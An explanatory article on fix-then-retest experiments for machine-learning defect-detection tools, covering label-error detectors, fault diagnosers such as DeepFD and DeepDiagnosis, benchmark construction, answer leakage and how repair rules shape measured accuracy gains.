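# Testing whether a defect-detection tool improves machine-learning models: fix-then-retest experiments

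## What a fix-then-retest experiment is

A fix-then-retest experiment tests whether a defect-detection tool improves machine-learning models. The tool inspects a model, its training code or its training data and reports a defect, such as a learning rate that is too high or a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". Someone fixes the defect, retrains the model and measures its accuracy again. If accuracy has gone up, researchers usually attribute the improvement to the tool.

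The design is appealing because it measures what people want from a defect-detection tool. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), which presents a detector of wrong labels, treats a better model as the real goal and flags as a means to it. Many evaluations nevertheless check only the flags. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compares tools that find and repair faults in deep-learning programs, and criticises earlier evaluations for not checking whether a repair improved the faulty model.

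### Basic terms

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to bring the model's outputs on a set of examples closer to the right answers. For a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, labels serve as the right answers. A label is the category that a person or another program has assigned to an example, and it is sometimes wrong. Most of the defect-detection tools discussed here work on neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple units called neurons.

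Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the number of epochs (passes through the training examples) and the loss function (the formula that measures how wrong an output is). Training also depends on chance, since the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of one training run. The same program and data produce a slightly different model when the seed changes.

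Developers split their data into three parts. They train the model on the training split, compare settings on the validation split, and hold back the test split until the end to stand in for new data. Accuracy is the share of test items that the model classifies correctly. An accuracy gain is accuracy after a repair minus accuracy before it, in percentage points.

A defect is a fault in the training program, the training data or the trained weights that makes the model worse than it should be. A flag is a tool's report that a defect is present. A diagnosis is a flag that also gives a cause, such as "learning rate too high". A repair is the change that someone makes in response. The tool's precision is the share of its flags that point to real defects, and its recall is the share of the real defects that it flags.

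### What the tools inspect

One kind of tool inspects the training program, either by reading the code without running it (static analysis) or by recording what happens while the model trains (dynamic analysis). Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025) combine the two in a tool named DEFault, described in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*.

*DeepDiagnosis* (Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues, 2022) describes a purely dynamic tool. The tool records the weights, the outputs of each layer and the gradients (the quantities that determine each adjustment of the weights), and checks them for eight symptoms. One symptom, "dead node", means that more than 70% of the units in a layer have stopped responding. A decision tree of 24 rules then maps the symptom and its location to one of seven kinds of change, such as a different optimizer or learning rate. The rules use thresholds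 from earlier work. To check the learning rate, the tool divides the size of the gradients by the size of the weights. The ratio should be about 0.001, and if it is well above that, the tool reports that the learning rate is "too high".

*DeepFD* replaces such hand-written thresholds with learned ones. To build it, Cao, Wen and colleagues (2022) inserted faults of five types into 233 working programs, producing 4,460 faulty variants. They recorded 20 quantities during each training run and summarised each quantity in eight statistics, giving 160 numbers per run. They then trained three simple classifiers to recognise the fault types from those numbers. DeepFD reports every fault type that any of the three classifiers predicts, which favours recall over precision.

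A second kind of tool inspects the data. Detectors of wrong labels typically train a model and then use it to give each example's label a trust score, as Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) explain in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*. The developer then removes or relabels the examples with low scores. Confident learning, a widely used detector that Northcutt and Jiang (2019) present in *Confident Learning*, estimates how often examples that truly belong to one class carry the label of another. It found wrong labels even in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that people had presumed clean. Its thresholds favor precision, so it can miss many wrong labels. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* reports that confident learning caught only 42.3% of the wrong labels in PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays.

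The remaining tools inspect the trained weights. DeepFault, for example, counts how often each neuron was active when the network's output was correct and when it was wrong, computes a suspicion score from the counts, and generates new examples for further training. Apricot adjusts the weights directly and needs no additional data. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) covers this type of tool. Cao and colleagues object that "neuron 212 is suspicious" gives a developer nothing to act on, and that adjusting weights after training can hide a bad loss function or optimizer that is still in the program.

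### From flag to second measurement

Whatever the tool inspects, the experiment is a chain of four steps. The tool raises a flag, someone makes a repair, the model goes through training again, and someone measures its accuracy again. (Tools that edit weights directly may skip the renewed training.)

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports a complete fix-then-retest experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, using two sets of labels from human annotators. The repair was to drop every flagged example and train again. Mean test accuracy over five runs rose from 94.6% to 96.3% with the cleaner set of labels and from 72.1% to 89.1% with the dirtier one. According to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), about 9% of the labels in the cleaner set are wrong and about 40% in the dirtier one, so accuracy rose more where there were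 more wrong labels to remove.

Despite results like these, a tool's detection score may not predict its usefulness, because each step between detecting defects and improving the model can fail.

A flag can be accurate and still concern something that does the model little harm. Wardat and colleagues ran several tools on 188 models with no known bugs. UMLAUT, an older tool that checks training programs against rules of thumb, reported for all 35 of the CIFAR-10 models that the input data exceeded typical limits. The values did lie outside the range from −1 to 1, but nobody had found anything wrong with the models. DeepDiagnosis reported dead nodes in 21 of the same 35. We can't tell from the flags alone whether these were false alarms or defects that nobody had noticed. DeepDiagnosis also reported a numerical problem in a digit classifier from the same collection, and when Wardat and colleagues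 looked into it, they found an accuracy of 20%, so having no known bugs did not guarantee that a model worked well.

A tool may also correctly flag a faulty program without suggesting a usable repair. DeepDiagnosis flagged 46 of 53 programs with known bugs but named the right change for only 28. On a different set of 52 faulty programs, Cao and colleagues found that DeepFD detected 47 and diagnosed 27, while UMLAUT detected 50 and diagnosed 14. They counted a program as diagnosed if the tool named even one of its faults. Most of UMLAUT's detections came from its assumption that the last layer must use softmax, a function that turns outputs into probabilities over several classes, but many correct programs don't use softmax. The gap between detection and diagnosis is smaller for DEFault, which has a recall of about 94% for detecting faulty programs and about 63% for diagnosing the cause.

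To repair a wrong label, someone has to supply the right one, though the repair seems easier because the flag identifies which example to check. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* assumes that relabelling always succeeds, but acknowledges that in practice it can leave errors in place or add new ones. In one comparison in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), two correction methods left the same share of wrong labels in the data, 14.8%, but the paper still concludes that the benefit to the later model depends on which examples a method corrects, as well as on how many.

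The developer may also ignore the flag, in which case even a perfect detector changes nothing. Experiments with developers could measure how often that happens. When the developer does act on a flag, the flag may be wrong, and Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) point out in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* that a report which puts a fault in the wrong place misleads debugging and wastes the developer's time.

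Accuracy can also rise when the flag is false. A badly configured model can be improved in many ways, and a developer who changes settings because of a false flag may happen to find one of them. Kim and colleagues included among their repair methods a random search, which tried new hyperparameters without any diagnosis. Given 20 times the original model's training time, the search found statistically significant improvements for 17 of 30 faulty models. If a tool had issued an arbitrary diagnosis before each search, it would have looked fairly successful.

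### Three claims behind one gain

Readers of a report that accuracy rose after a repair tend to draw three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: the defect was real, the diagnosis was right, and the tool helped.

A defect is real if what the tool flagged was making the model worse. A gain on the retest supports this if the repair removed what was flagged and little else changed between the two measurements. The second condition is easy to violate because retraining changes the model even without a repair, and run-to-run variation alone can produce a small gain.

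The diagnosis can be wrong even when the defect is real and the gain is large. Cao and colleagues describe a developer's small network for the XOR problem, in which the right answer is "true" when exactly one of two inputs is true. Its accuracy stuck at around 50%, no better than guessing. According to the researchers, the program had three faults: the learning rate, the loss function and too few epochs. DeepFD reported those three and also the activation function, the formula that each neuron applies to its input. After repairs to all four, accuracy reached 100%. This shows that the repairs worked as a set, but not that the activation function needed changing, because the other three repairs may have produced the whole gain.

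Even a single successful repair is much better evidence that the change works on this model than that it reversed the original mistake, since several quite different changes may fix the same model. Kim and colleagues took faulty models with a known fix and searched for other settings that did at least as well. They found an average of 69 alternatives for each deliberately inserted fault and 28 for each fault from a real program. When they also accepted these alternatives as correct answers, DeepFD's recall rose from 0.31 to 0.61, with no change to the tool. They also asked OpenAI's GPT language models to repair the programs without telling them what the fault was. GPT-4's typical repair improved accuracy as much as the known fix, but for the inserted faults, the GPT repairs contained on average only 18% of the kinds of change that made up that fix.

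Judging whether the tool helped requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The developer might have found the same defect in ten minutes by looking at the training curve, or fixed the model without ever learning what was wrong. Kim and colleagues had planned to pass the tools' diagnoses on to the repair methods, which would have shown whether a diagnosis makes a repair better. They dropped the plan because the language models already repaired most of the programs nearly perfectly without a diagnosis. In a preliminary trial, a prompt that pointed GPT to the faulty hyperparameters had left the outcome largely unchanged. This suggests that diagnosis adds little on these programs, many of which are small and simple, but it is weak evidence about harder ones.

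The absence of a gain is just as ambiguous. A tool may find a real defect and correctly identify its cause, but the developer may then replace a learning rate that was too high with one that is too low, leaving accuracy unchanged. The experiment then fails to show that the tool helped, even though its diagnosis was correct.

### A running example

Suppose a classifier scores 90.0% on a test split of 10,000 items. A tool inspects the training program and flags a defect. A developer makes a repair and retrains the model, which then scores 90.6% on the same items.

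The accuracy gain is 0.6 percentage points: 9,060 correct answers where there had been 9,000. Someone who wanted to make more of it could say that errors fell by 6%, from 1,000 to 940, which is equally true. (Papers use both forms. The 33.8% that *Adaptive Label Error Detection* reports for a model trained on cleaned data is a reduction in errors, not a gain in points.)

To interpret the 60 additional correct answers, a reader needs to know whether the defect arose in ordinary work or the experimenters planted it for the tool to find. The reader also needs to know what the developer changed, and whether the tool suggested that change or only reported that something was wrong. The second training run may have lasted longer than the first or used another seed, so the unrepaired program should also be retrained, perhaps ten times, to see what it scores and how much its scores vary. Perhaps the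 developer tried five repairs and kept the one that did best on these same 10,000 items. The 60 additional correct answers are also a net figure. The repaired model could have corrected 60 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 400 and made 340 new ones, which would matter to a user who depended on some of those 340 answers. Finally, the reader needs to know what the developer would have done that afternoon without the tool.

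## Choosing the defects

The result of a fix-then-retest experiment applies only to defects like the ones it tested. Researchers either insert defects into working programs or collect defects that developers introduced by accident. They usually assemble these into a benchmark, a fixed collection of defective programs. Each program has a reference fix, the repair that counts as correct.

### Seeded and real faults

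A seeded fault is one that experimenters insert on purpose. (The name is unrelated to the random seed of a training run.) The reference fix is the original program, so nobody has to work out what went wrong. Experimenters can make as many seeded faults as they have computing time to train the faulty models, and they can make the faults mild or severe. But the faults they choose may be quite different from the mistakes developers make.

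DeepCrime, a tool for seeding faults, narrows that gap by copying mistakes that developers have made. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024), DeepCrime's 24 types of change come from 793 real faults. The changes affect the training data, hyperparameters, activation functions and starting weights, among other things. DeepCrime makes its change before training, and the faulty program then trains from scratch. Other tools alter a finished model, for example by adding random noise to its weights. This takes much less computation, but Kim and colleagues object that nobody designed such changes to resemble real faults. Changes to a finished model also suit a fix-then-retest experiment badly, because running the original training program again would remove the fault without anyone diagnosing it.

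DeepCrime seeds one fault per program and cannot insert faults into a network's layers. Real programs often have several faults, or faults in the layers. Jahan and colleagues, who built the training set for DEFault, traced about 22% of the faults they examined to the layers. They therefore extended DeepCrime with ten types of layer fault. They also combined faults in some programs, which contain three types on average.

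Most real faults in these benchmarks come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, or from GitHub, where developers publish code and record each change to it. For the DeepFD benchmark, Cao and colleagues drew 58 faulty programs from earlier collections of 3,003 Stack Overflow posts and 2,328 GitHub changes. They left out GitHub projects whose training data they could not get, and programs that crash, which they said experienced developers rarely write. This selection probably favours small programs that run on well-known datasets.

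Some evaluations use both seeded and real faults. In *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) tried their debugging tool on programs with one seeded fault each and on 20 real programs, half from Stack Overflow and half from GitHub. Kim and colleagues also used both, and they describe their selection in enough detail to show how each step changes what the result means.

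### From 850 seeded faults to 25

Kim and colleagues began with 850 faulty programs from DeepCrime's published materials. The programs are versions of six neural networks. Four of the networks recognise handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images, news topics or speakers' voices, one estimates where an eye is looking, and one steers a self-driving car.

They first kept only the programs that did significantly worse than the original on the test data. "Significantly" means that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time, and that the difference is not negligible. This step excludes programming errors that cause harm without significantly lowering test accuracy. Ben Braiek and Khomh warn that test accuracy is a poor guide to whether a training program is correct, and they cite models that did equally well on test data but behaved very differently in use. A benchmark built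 this way can't show whether a tool finds these excluded errors. DEFault's training set has the same limit, since Jahan and colleagues labelled a program "correct" if the inserted fault had not significantly lowered its accuracy.

Kim and colleagues then removed all faults in the training data because they wanted to compare tools that repair programs. Their results therefore provide no evidence about detectors of wrong labels.

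The researchers then removed faults that were too mild or too severe, reasoning that mild faults might be too hard to repair and severe ones too easy to find. For models that predict a number, they kept faults that raised the loss to between 1.5 and 5 times its original value. The paper words the limits for classifiers confusingly, but it probably means that a fault had to lower accuracy by at least 15 percentage points and leave the model with at least a tenth of its original accuracy.

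The published results do not quite fit these limits. One CIFAR-10 fault was kept although it lowered accuracy by only eight points, from 70% to 62%, and one fault in the eye-gaze model multiplied the loss by nearly nine. Two faulty digit classifiers were also kept with accuracies of 10% and 11%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The upper limit on severity therefore excluded few, if any, useless digit classifiers.

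The lower limit matters more for estimating the gain to expect from a tool. Thirteen of the remaining seeded faults are in the digit, image and news classifiers. Going by the accuracies in the paper, undoing them would raise accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, so even a mediocre tool could show a large average gain. The repair in the running example gained 0.6 points. If the defect lowered accuracy by only that much, it would not have qualified for this benchmark, and the tool's average gain there would be no guide to the gain the developer in the example could expect.

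Finally, where several faults of one type were left for the same model, Kim and colleagues picked one at random. This reduced the computation needed, but it also means that a common mistake can count as much as a rare one. The result is an average over types of fault, so a tool that handles only the most common types well would look worse here than in ordinary use.

That left 25 seeded faults. The repair experiments excluded four of them, in the speaker and driving models, because a single run took more than 48 hours. The comparison of diagnosis tools used only the 13 faults in the digit, image and news classifiers, because DeepDiagnosis did not work with the other models. Seven of the 13 are in the news classifier.

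### From 58 real faults to nine

Kim and colleagues drew their real faults from the 58 programs that Cao and colleagues had collected. They compared each program, its training data and its reference fix with the original post or code change, then ran the faulty and repaired versions. They discarded a program if it did not match its source, if the fault did not appear, or if the fix brought no statistically significant improvement. Nine programs remained, all from Stack Overflow.

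The last condition is hard to avoid, because an experiment that compares a tool's repair with a reference fix needs a fix that works. But it excludes defects that nobody knew how to repair. In ordinary work, a tool would flag some of those too, and the developer would spend time on them and gain nothing. Average gains on such a benchmark therefore overstate what a developer would gain per flag. The available gains are again large. For the eight classifiers among the nine programs, the reference fix raises accuracy by 45 points on average.

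The same five researchers also audited real-fault benchmarks more broadly (Jahangirova et al.). They required that the faulty code match its source, that the fix match the one reported there, that the training data be those the developer used, and that those data be realistic. Of 305 faults from five benchmarks, 47 met all four conditions. The researchers then waived the two data conditions for array-shape faults, which do not depend on realistic data, leaving 90 faults to reproduce. They ran each faulty and each repaired version 20 times. Where the symptom was poor performance, they counted a fault as reproduced only if the worst run of the repaired version did at least as well as the best run of the faulty one. They reproduced 49 of the 90.

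Two of the nine real faults in the benchmark of Kim and colleagues appear in the audit as examples of what can go wrong. In one, the developer said he was working on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but the code in his post instead generated 10,000 rows of 128 ones and 10,000 rows of 128 zeros. The benchmark uses the same data. A network that learns to tell all ones from all zeros provides little evidence of how a tool would perform on a real task.

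The other is a digit classifier with an accuracy of 10%. According to the accepted answer on Stack Overflow, the developer had mistakenly rescaled the training labels instead of the test data, and correcting this would raise accuracy to 95%. The reference fix in the benchmark makes that correction, but it also changes two activation functions and the batch size (the number of examples processed per training step). One of the new activation functions is unsuitable for choosing among ten digits. Kim and colleagues list data preprocessing, activation function and batch size as three separate faults. A tool that reported only the developer's actual mistake, the preprocessing error, would get credit for one fault out of three.

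Kim and colleagues concede that most real faults in the existing collections come from toy programs, often with small or randomly generated datasets. This is partly why they added seeded faults from DeepCrime, whose models are larger and more varied. The benchmark's seeded faults are therefore in more realistic models, but the mistakes themselves are less realistic than the real faults.

### More than one right answer

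Even a faithful reference fix is only one of several working repairs. Suppose a benchmark lists the learning rate as the fault, but a tool identifies the optimizer, the procedure that uses gradients to update the weights. The tool gets no credit, even though a different optimizer might have fixed the model just as well.

Kim and colleagues found their alternative repairs with a search called neutrality analysis. The search trains a starting program ten times and takes the mean accuracy (or mean loss, if the model predicts a number). It then makes variants, each with one hyperparameter changed, and trains each ten times as well. A variant stays in the search if its mean is at least as good as that of the program it came from, and the five best become the next starting points. Any variant that at least matches the reference fix counts as an alternative repair. The search ends after 48 hours,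 or earlier if no variants are left to extend. The paper is inconsistent about where the search begins. The algorithm starts from the faulty program, but the example graph starts from the reference fix. A search that starts from the fix will tend to find repairs similar to it.

The number of alternatives varies widely between faults, with averages of 69 per seeded fault and 28 per real fault. The three faults in the digit classifier account for 701 of the 899 alternatives to seeded faults, probably because digit recognition is so easy that many settings reach 99%. The search found no alternatives for two seeded and two real faults. One of these is the digit program with the wrongly rescaled labels, where the search had little chance of success because it could not change data preprocessing. The time limit also favours models that train quickly. Because the mean of ten trainings still varies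 by chance, some alternatives may actually be slightly worse than the reference fix.

Alternative fixes for real faults differ from the reference fix in 6.3 hyperparameters on average, compared with 2.2 for seeded faults.

Kim and colleagues then scored the diagnosis tools twice, first against the reference fix and then against whichever accepted repair best matched each diagnosis. In the first scoring, recall is the share of the fault types in the reference fix that the tool reported, and precision is the share of the types it reported that are in the reference fix. The tools include Neuralint, which checks a program's structure against 23 rules without running it, and GPT-4, which they gave the program and asked for a list of its faults.

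| Tool | Recall, 13 seeded faults | Recall, 9 real faults | Recall, all | Recall, all, with alternatives | Precision, all | Precision, all, with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.37 or 0.41 |
| Neuralint | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| UMLAUT | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
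| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

DeepFD has two entries for precision because the paper gives 0.37 in its table of individual faults and 0.41 in its summary table. The individual results average 0.37, so the summary figure looks like an error.

DeepFD is the best of the older tools, and its recall doubles when alternative answers count as correct. The original scoring may have been unfair to it, or a longer list of right answers may make any answer more likely to match, even an arbitrary one. Scoring random lists of fault types against the same alternatives would help to distinguish these explanations. DeepFD also gets credit for vague diagnoses. It reports that an activation function is wrong but does not identify the layer, and Kim and colleagues calculate that its original recall would fall from 0.31 to 0.21 without credit for two such diagnoses. That would put it level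 with Neuralint and UMLAUT.

The table is also relevant to the choice between seeded and real faults. Neuralint, UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis, which all rely on hand-written rules, have much lower recall on real faults than on seeded ones. This is partly because the real programs contain 2.7 types of fault on average, and a tool that correctly names one of three has a recall of 0.33. But their precision is also less than half as high on real faults, although it should be easier to name a fault correctly when a program contains more of them. DeepFD, in contrast, has higher precision on real faults (0.30) than on seeded ones (0.11). These differences are weak evidence because there are only nine real programs, but they are reason enough to report results for seeded and real faults separately.

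### When a benchmark contains the answer

People who build a benchmark from past faults know how each one turned out, and some of that knowledge can get into the material the tools receive. The best evidence that this matters comes from ordinary software.

Defects4J is a widely used collection of 835 real bugs in Java programs, each with at least one test that fails because of it. Many tools for locating bugs rank a program's lines by how often failing and passing tests execute them, and treat lines run mostly by failing tests as suspects. In *Back to the Future!*, Chen, Rafi and colleagues (2023) traced the history of 1,655 of the failing tests in Defects4J. Developers had added 55% of them after someone reported the bug and had modified another 22%, nearly always in a way that helped to reproduce it. For example, one bug made a program misread the value "-something" as a new option. No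 test failed when the bug was reported. The developer wrote a test that used exactly this kind of input and submitted it with the fix.

Chen and colleagues then ran four ranking methods on 118 bugs whose tests developers had modified. One method, Ochiai, ranked a faulty line first for 49 bugs with the tests that Defects4J provides, but for only three with the program and tests as they stood just before the bug was reported. The modified tests may not explain the whole drop, because Ochiai's first-place hits also fell, from ten to two, for 105 bugs whose tests had stayed the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers had put their knowledge of the bug elsewhere, such as in code that sets up a test. Either way, the methods had done well using information that a developer facing a new bug would not have.

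Machine-learning benchmarks seldom come with tests of this kind, but knowledge of the fix can enter them in other ways, such as when the people who build the benchmark shape the fix themselves. Jahan and colleagues reproduced 60 faulty programs from Stack Overflow for their work on DEFault. Where the accepted answer did not fully solve the problem, they made further changes until the program worked, so all 60 repairs succeeded. Jahangirova and colleagues reject fixes that do not come from the original source, partly because researchers who have also built a tool may favour the repairs it suggests.

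The types of fault a tool can diagnose may also reflect the benchmark. DeepFD diagnoses only the five most common types in the collection that Cao and colleagues assembled to evaluate it. These types make up 74% of the faults there. If Cao and colleagues chose them because they were common in that collection, DeepFD will probably do less well on a new one.

A language model's training data may contain the answers to the defects it is tested on. All nine real faults in the benchmark of Kim and colleagues come from public posts with public answers, and GPT-4 may have learned from those posts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say that the seeded faults cannot have been in the training data. That claim is too strong, because DeepCrime's faulty programs were also public. GPT-4 did better on the seeded faults than on the real ones, which is some evidence against the idea that it had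 mainly memorised Stack Overflow answers, but the seeded programs are also easier because each has only one fault.

A language model may not need to have seen a faulty program before to repair it. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the news dataset are standard exercises, and a model trained on many working programs for them can suggest the usual settings without identifying the fault. Consistent with this, GPT-4's repairs brought all seven faulty news classifiers to the same accuracy, 81%, whatever the fault was. Knowing the usual settings is useful to a developer with a standard task, but it would help much less with a new dataset for which nobody has published good settings.

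### Larger models

Most of the programs described so far are small, and none is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. DEFault-bench, a benchmark introduced in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), partly fills this gap. It contains 5,556 labelled training runs covering seven transformers, including BERT and GPT-2, on nine language tasks.

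The benchmark has 52 types of seeded change, covering 45 causes that the researchers took from earlier catalogues of real faults. Twenty-three affect more general parts of the network, such as its activation functions and output layer, and the other 29 affect attention. A transformer processes text in small pieces called tokens, and the attention mechanism determines how much each token draws on the others. A mask marks the tokens to ignore. One seeded change replaces this mask with zeros, another swaps two of the sets of numbers used to compute attention, and a third removes a scaling step.

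Many real faults of this kind are silent. For example, a function in a widely used image-generation library merges three layers into one new layer but leaves the old layers in place. A developer who then tries to adapt the model trains add-ons to the old layers, which no longer affect the output. The program finishes without an error, and the only symptom is that training doesn't change the model's output. DeepFD and DEFault have no category for such a fault.

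DEFault-bench also gives more control over severity. Faults with adjustable strength appear at low, medium and high settings, because almost any test would expose the extreme cases. An experiment on these programs could report the gain at each level, which is more informative than one average over faults that passed a threshold. The researchers trained every faulty model with five fixed seeds and compared it with a clean model trained with the same seeds, so that any difference between them would point to the fault.

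But each program has only one fault, so the benchmark can't show how well a tool works on programs with several. Its models are also far smaller than commercial language models. The researchers capped them at 125 million weights because they had to train each one many times. Any fix-then-retest experiment also needs many training runs, because it has to train both the faulty and the repaired version of every program with several seeds.

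## Applying the repair

A fix-then-retest experiment tests a tool together with a repair rule, because flagging an example does not change the training data. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 training examples, 900 of which have wrong labels. One experimenter looks up the right labels, another deletes all 1,000 examples, and a third replaces each label with one that the tool proposes. They retrain on different data, so they will probably measure different accuracy gains from the same flags. The gain also depends on whether the model is retrained from scratch and on what else changes along with the repair.

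### Who makes the repair

In a benchmark, the experimenters know the right answers, so they can correctly repair whatever the tool finds. When it flags a wrong label, they restore the right one, and when it diagnoses a seeded fault, they restore the original setting. The resulting gain measures how well the tool finds defects, but it is usually larger than a developer would get from the same flags, because real repairs sometimes fail.

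*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* assumes perfect relabelling for this reason. Each detector flags as many examples as there are wrong labels in the dataset, so two cleaned datasets can differ only in which examples were flagged. Every wrong label that a detector misses therefore means one flag on a right label, and precision equals recall. With perfect relabelling, the share of labels still wrong after cleaning is the original share multiplied by the share missed. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the detector misses a tenth of them, 2% are wrong afterwards. Flags on right labels do no harm here, because perfect relabelling leaves those labels unchanged. In practice, though, a developer rarely knows how many labels are wrong and has to spend time checking the wrongly flagged examples.

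Some tools make the repair themselves. AutoTrainer, a tool for faulty training programs, tries changes from a built-in list until the symptom disappears, whereas Wardat and colleagues designed DeepDiagnosis to leave the repair to the developer. When the tool makes the repair, the measured gain reflects both the diagnosis and the repair, so it can be large even if the diagnosis contributes little. For example, when AutoTrainer changes the learning rate, it first tries a standard value, 0.01 or 0.001 depending on the optimizer, and multiplies or divides that by ten only if the problem persists. A standard learning rate would help many badly configured programs, whatever problem the tool had found.

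For tools that only flag problems, experimenters can script the repair, with a rule such as "delete every flagged example" or "halve the learning rate". A script makes the same repair every time, so the experiment is easy to repeat with many seeds. But a correct diagnosis doesn't improve the tool's result if the script can't act on it.

People are the most realistic repairers, but they are slow and make mistakes. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had crowd workers check labels in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. The labels are boxes drawn around pedestrians, and detection tools flagged places where a box seemed missing or badly placed. Workers answered short questions about one box at a time. Asking 11 people whether a box contained a pedestrian took about 38 seconds of work in total. Asking first whether it contained a real human and then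 what the person was doing, with 11 answers to each question, took 57 seconds. At the slower rate, 1,000 flags would take nearly 16 hours of work.

To see whether the workers introduced new errors, Penquitt and colleagues compared their answers with a more thorough set of labels, built from an average of 48 answers per box. They warn that low-quality checking might add more errors than it fixes. Good checking can't make up for poor detection, because people check only the places the tool flags, and even the best detectors missed up to 66% of the label errors. An experiment with human repairers therefore measures the tool, the people and their instructions together.

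### Relabelling, removing or down-weighting

Deleting the 1,000 flagged examples from the start of this section removes 900 mislabelled examples and 100 correctly labelled ones. Automatic relabelling keeps all 1,000, but the proposed labels may be wrong. If the tool proposes the right label for 73% of the mislabelled examples, it corrects 657 and leaves 243 wrong. It also makes the 100 correct labels wrong, because it proposes a different label for every example it flags. The developer then has 657 more correctly labelled examples than after deletion, but also 343 more wrong labels.

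The 73% comes from *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. Its detector, the label-swap audit, both flags examples and proposes new labels for them. The audit computes how each training example would change the model's weights and compares the pattern of changes with the average pattern for each class. It then gives the example the label of the most similar other class and computes the pattern again. If the example fits that class better than it fitted its own, the audit flags it and proposes the new label. Across 19 sets of experiments, the audit proposed the true class for 39% to 93% of the wrong labels, with a median of 73%.

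The paper's retraining experiment nevertheless tests only removal. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* suggests that removal should work even when detection is imperfect, because wrong labels often do more harm than the additional data does good. The results support this. The full experiment, including the two results given in the first section, covered 22 combinations of a noisy dataset and one of two image models, with five runs each. Each retraining used the same settings and seed as the original run. For comparison, the researchers also deleted the same number of examples at random. Removing the flagged examples raised mean accuracy in all 22 combinations, by 11.6 points on average and by up to 47. Random removal changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points.

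The table gives the change in each of the five runs for one of the models. The top row uses CIFAR-10H, in which each image has the label that one randomly chosen annotator gave it. The second and third rows use the human-labelled versions of CIFAR-10 from the first section.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Change after removing flagged examples (points) | Change after removing random examples (points) |
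|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 5% | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.0, −0.1, 0.2, 0.0, 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, cleaner human labels | 9% | 1.8, 1.8, 1.6, 1.5, 1.4 | 0.3, 0.3, −0.5, 0.0, −0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, dirtier human labels | 40% | 17.5, 16.2, 16.7, 17.6, 16.9 | 1.3, 0.2, 1.3, 1.0, 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, clean labels | 0% | −0.2, 0.0, −0.2, −0.1, 0.2 | −0.3, 0.0, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2 |

With 9% or 40% of the labels wrong, any single run would have led to the right conclusion. With 5% wrong, the gain was positive in every run but so small that one run would have proved little, because random removal sometimes gained 0.2 points as well.

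Removal can also work when many of the flags are false. The researchers repeated the experiment with confident learning, the widely used detector from the first section, on 11 noisy datasets. Mean accuracy after retraining was 90.2% with the audit and 90.3% with confident learning. Accuracy was higher with confident learning on all six datasets with real errors made by annotators or copied from web pages, by between 0.1 and 3.2 points, and higher with the audit on four of the five datasets in which the researchers had changed labels at random.

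The likely explanation is that the audit flags errors more precisely but misses more of them. On CIFAR-100N, a set of human labels for images in 100 classes, 95.5% of the examples the audit removed had wrong labels, compared with 84.2% for confident learning. But confident learning removed far more examples, so the wrong labels it removed made up about 28% of the training set, compared with about 20% for the audit. Accuracy reached 78.9% with confident learning and 75.7% with the audit.

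In Food-101N, a set of food photographs with labels from the web, only 44.7% of the examples that confident learning removed were mislabelled, according to a human check. Accuracy still rose from 80.3% to 82.3%. So a gain after removal doesn't show that most of the flags were right, and a developer who took it as proof might throw away many good examples, including rare ones that the model needs.

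There are gentler repairs than deletion. One is to discard the label but keep the image, and train with a method that can learn from unlabelled data. Another is to give doubtful labels less weight. CANOLA, the correction method in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, combines lower weights with gradual relabelling. It first trains two models, one on all the data and one on a growing subset of examples whose labels seem reliable. From these it estimates how often each class receives the label of each other class. For classes *c* and *c′*, the estimate is

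$$T_{c,c'}=\frac{\sum_i P(y_i=c\mid x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[\tilde y_i=c']}{\sum_i P(y_i=c\mid x_i)}$$

where $P(y_i=c\mid x_i)$ is the probability, according to the model trained on reliable examples, that example *i* belongs to class *c*. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\tilde y_i=c']$ is 1 if the example's given label is *c′* and 0 otherwise. If the model assigns a total probability of 1,000 to "cat" across the dataset, and 150 of that falls on images labelled "dog", the estimated chance that a cat carries the label "dog" is 15%.

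CANOLA uses these estimates to train a model that relies less on doubtful labels. Once the loss has settled, it blends the model's predictions with the existing labels. For example, if an image is labelled "dog" but the model gives a probability of 80% for cat and 20% for dog, blending with equal weights produces a new label of 60% dog and 40% cat. CANOLA then repeats the procedure with the new labels until they stop changing. This cautious relabelling is meant to avoid the risk that a model trained on its own mistaken predictions becomes more confident in them.

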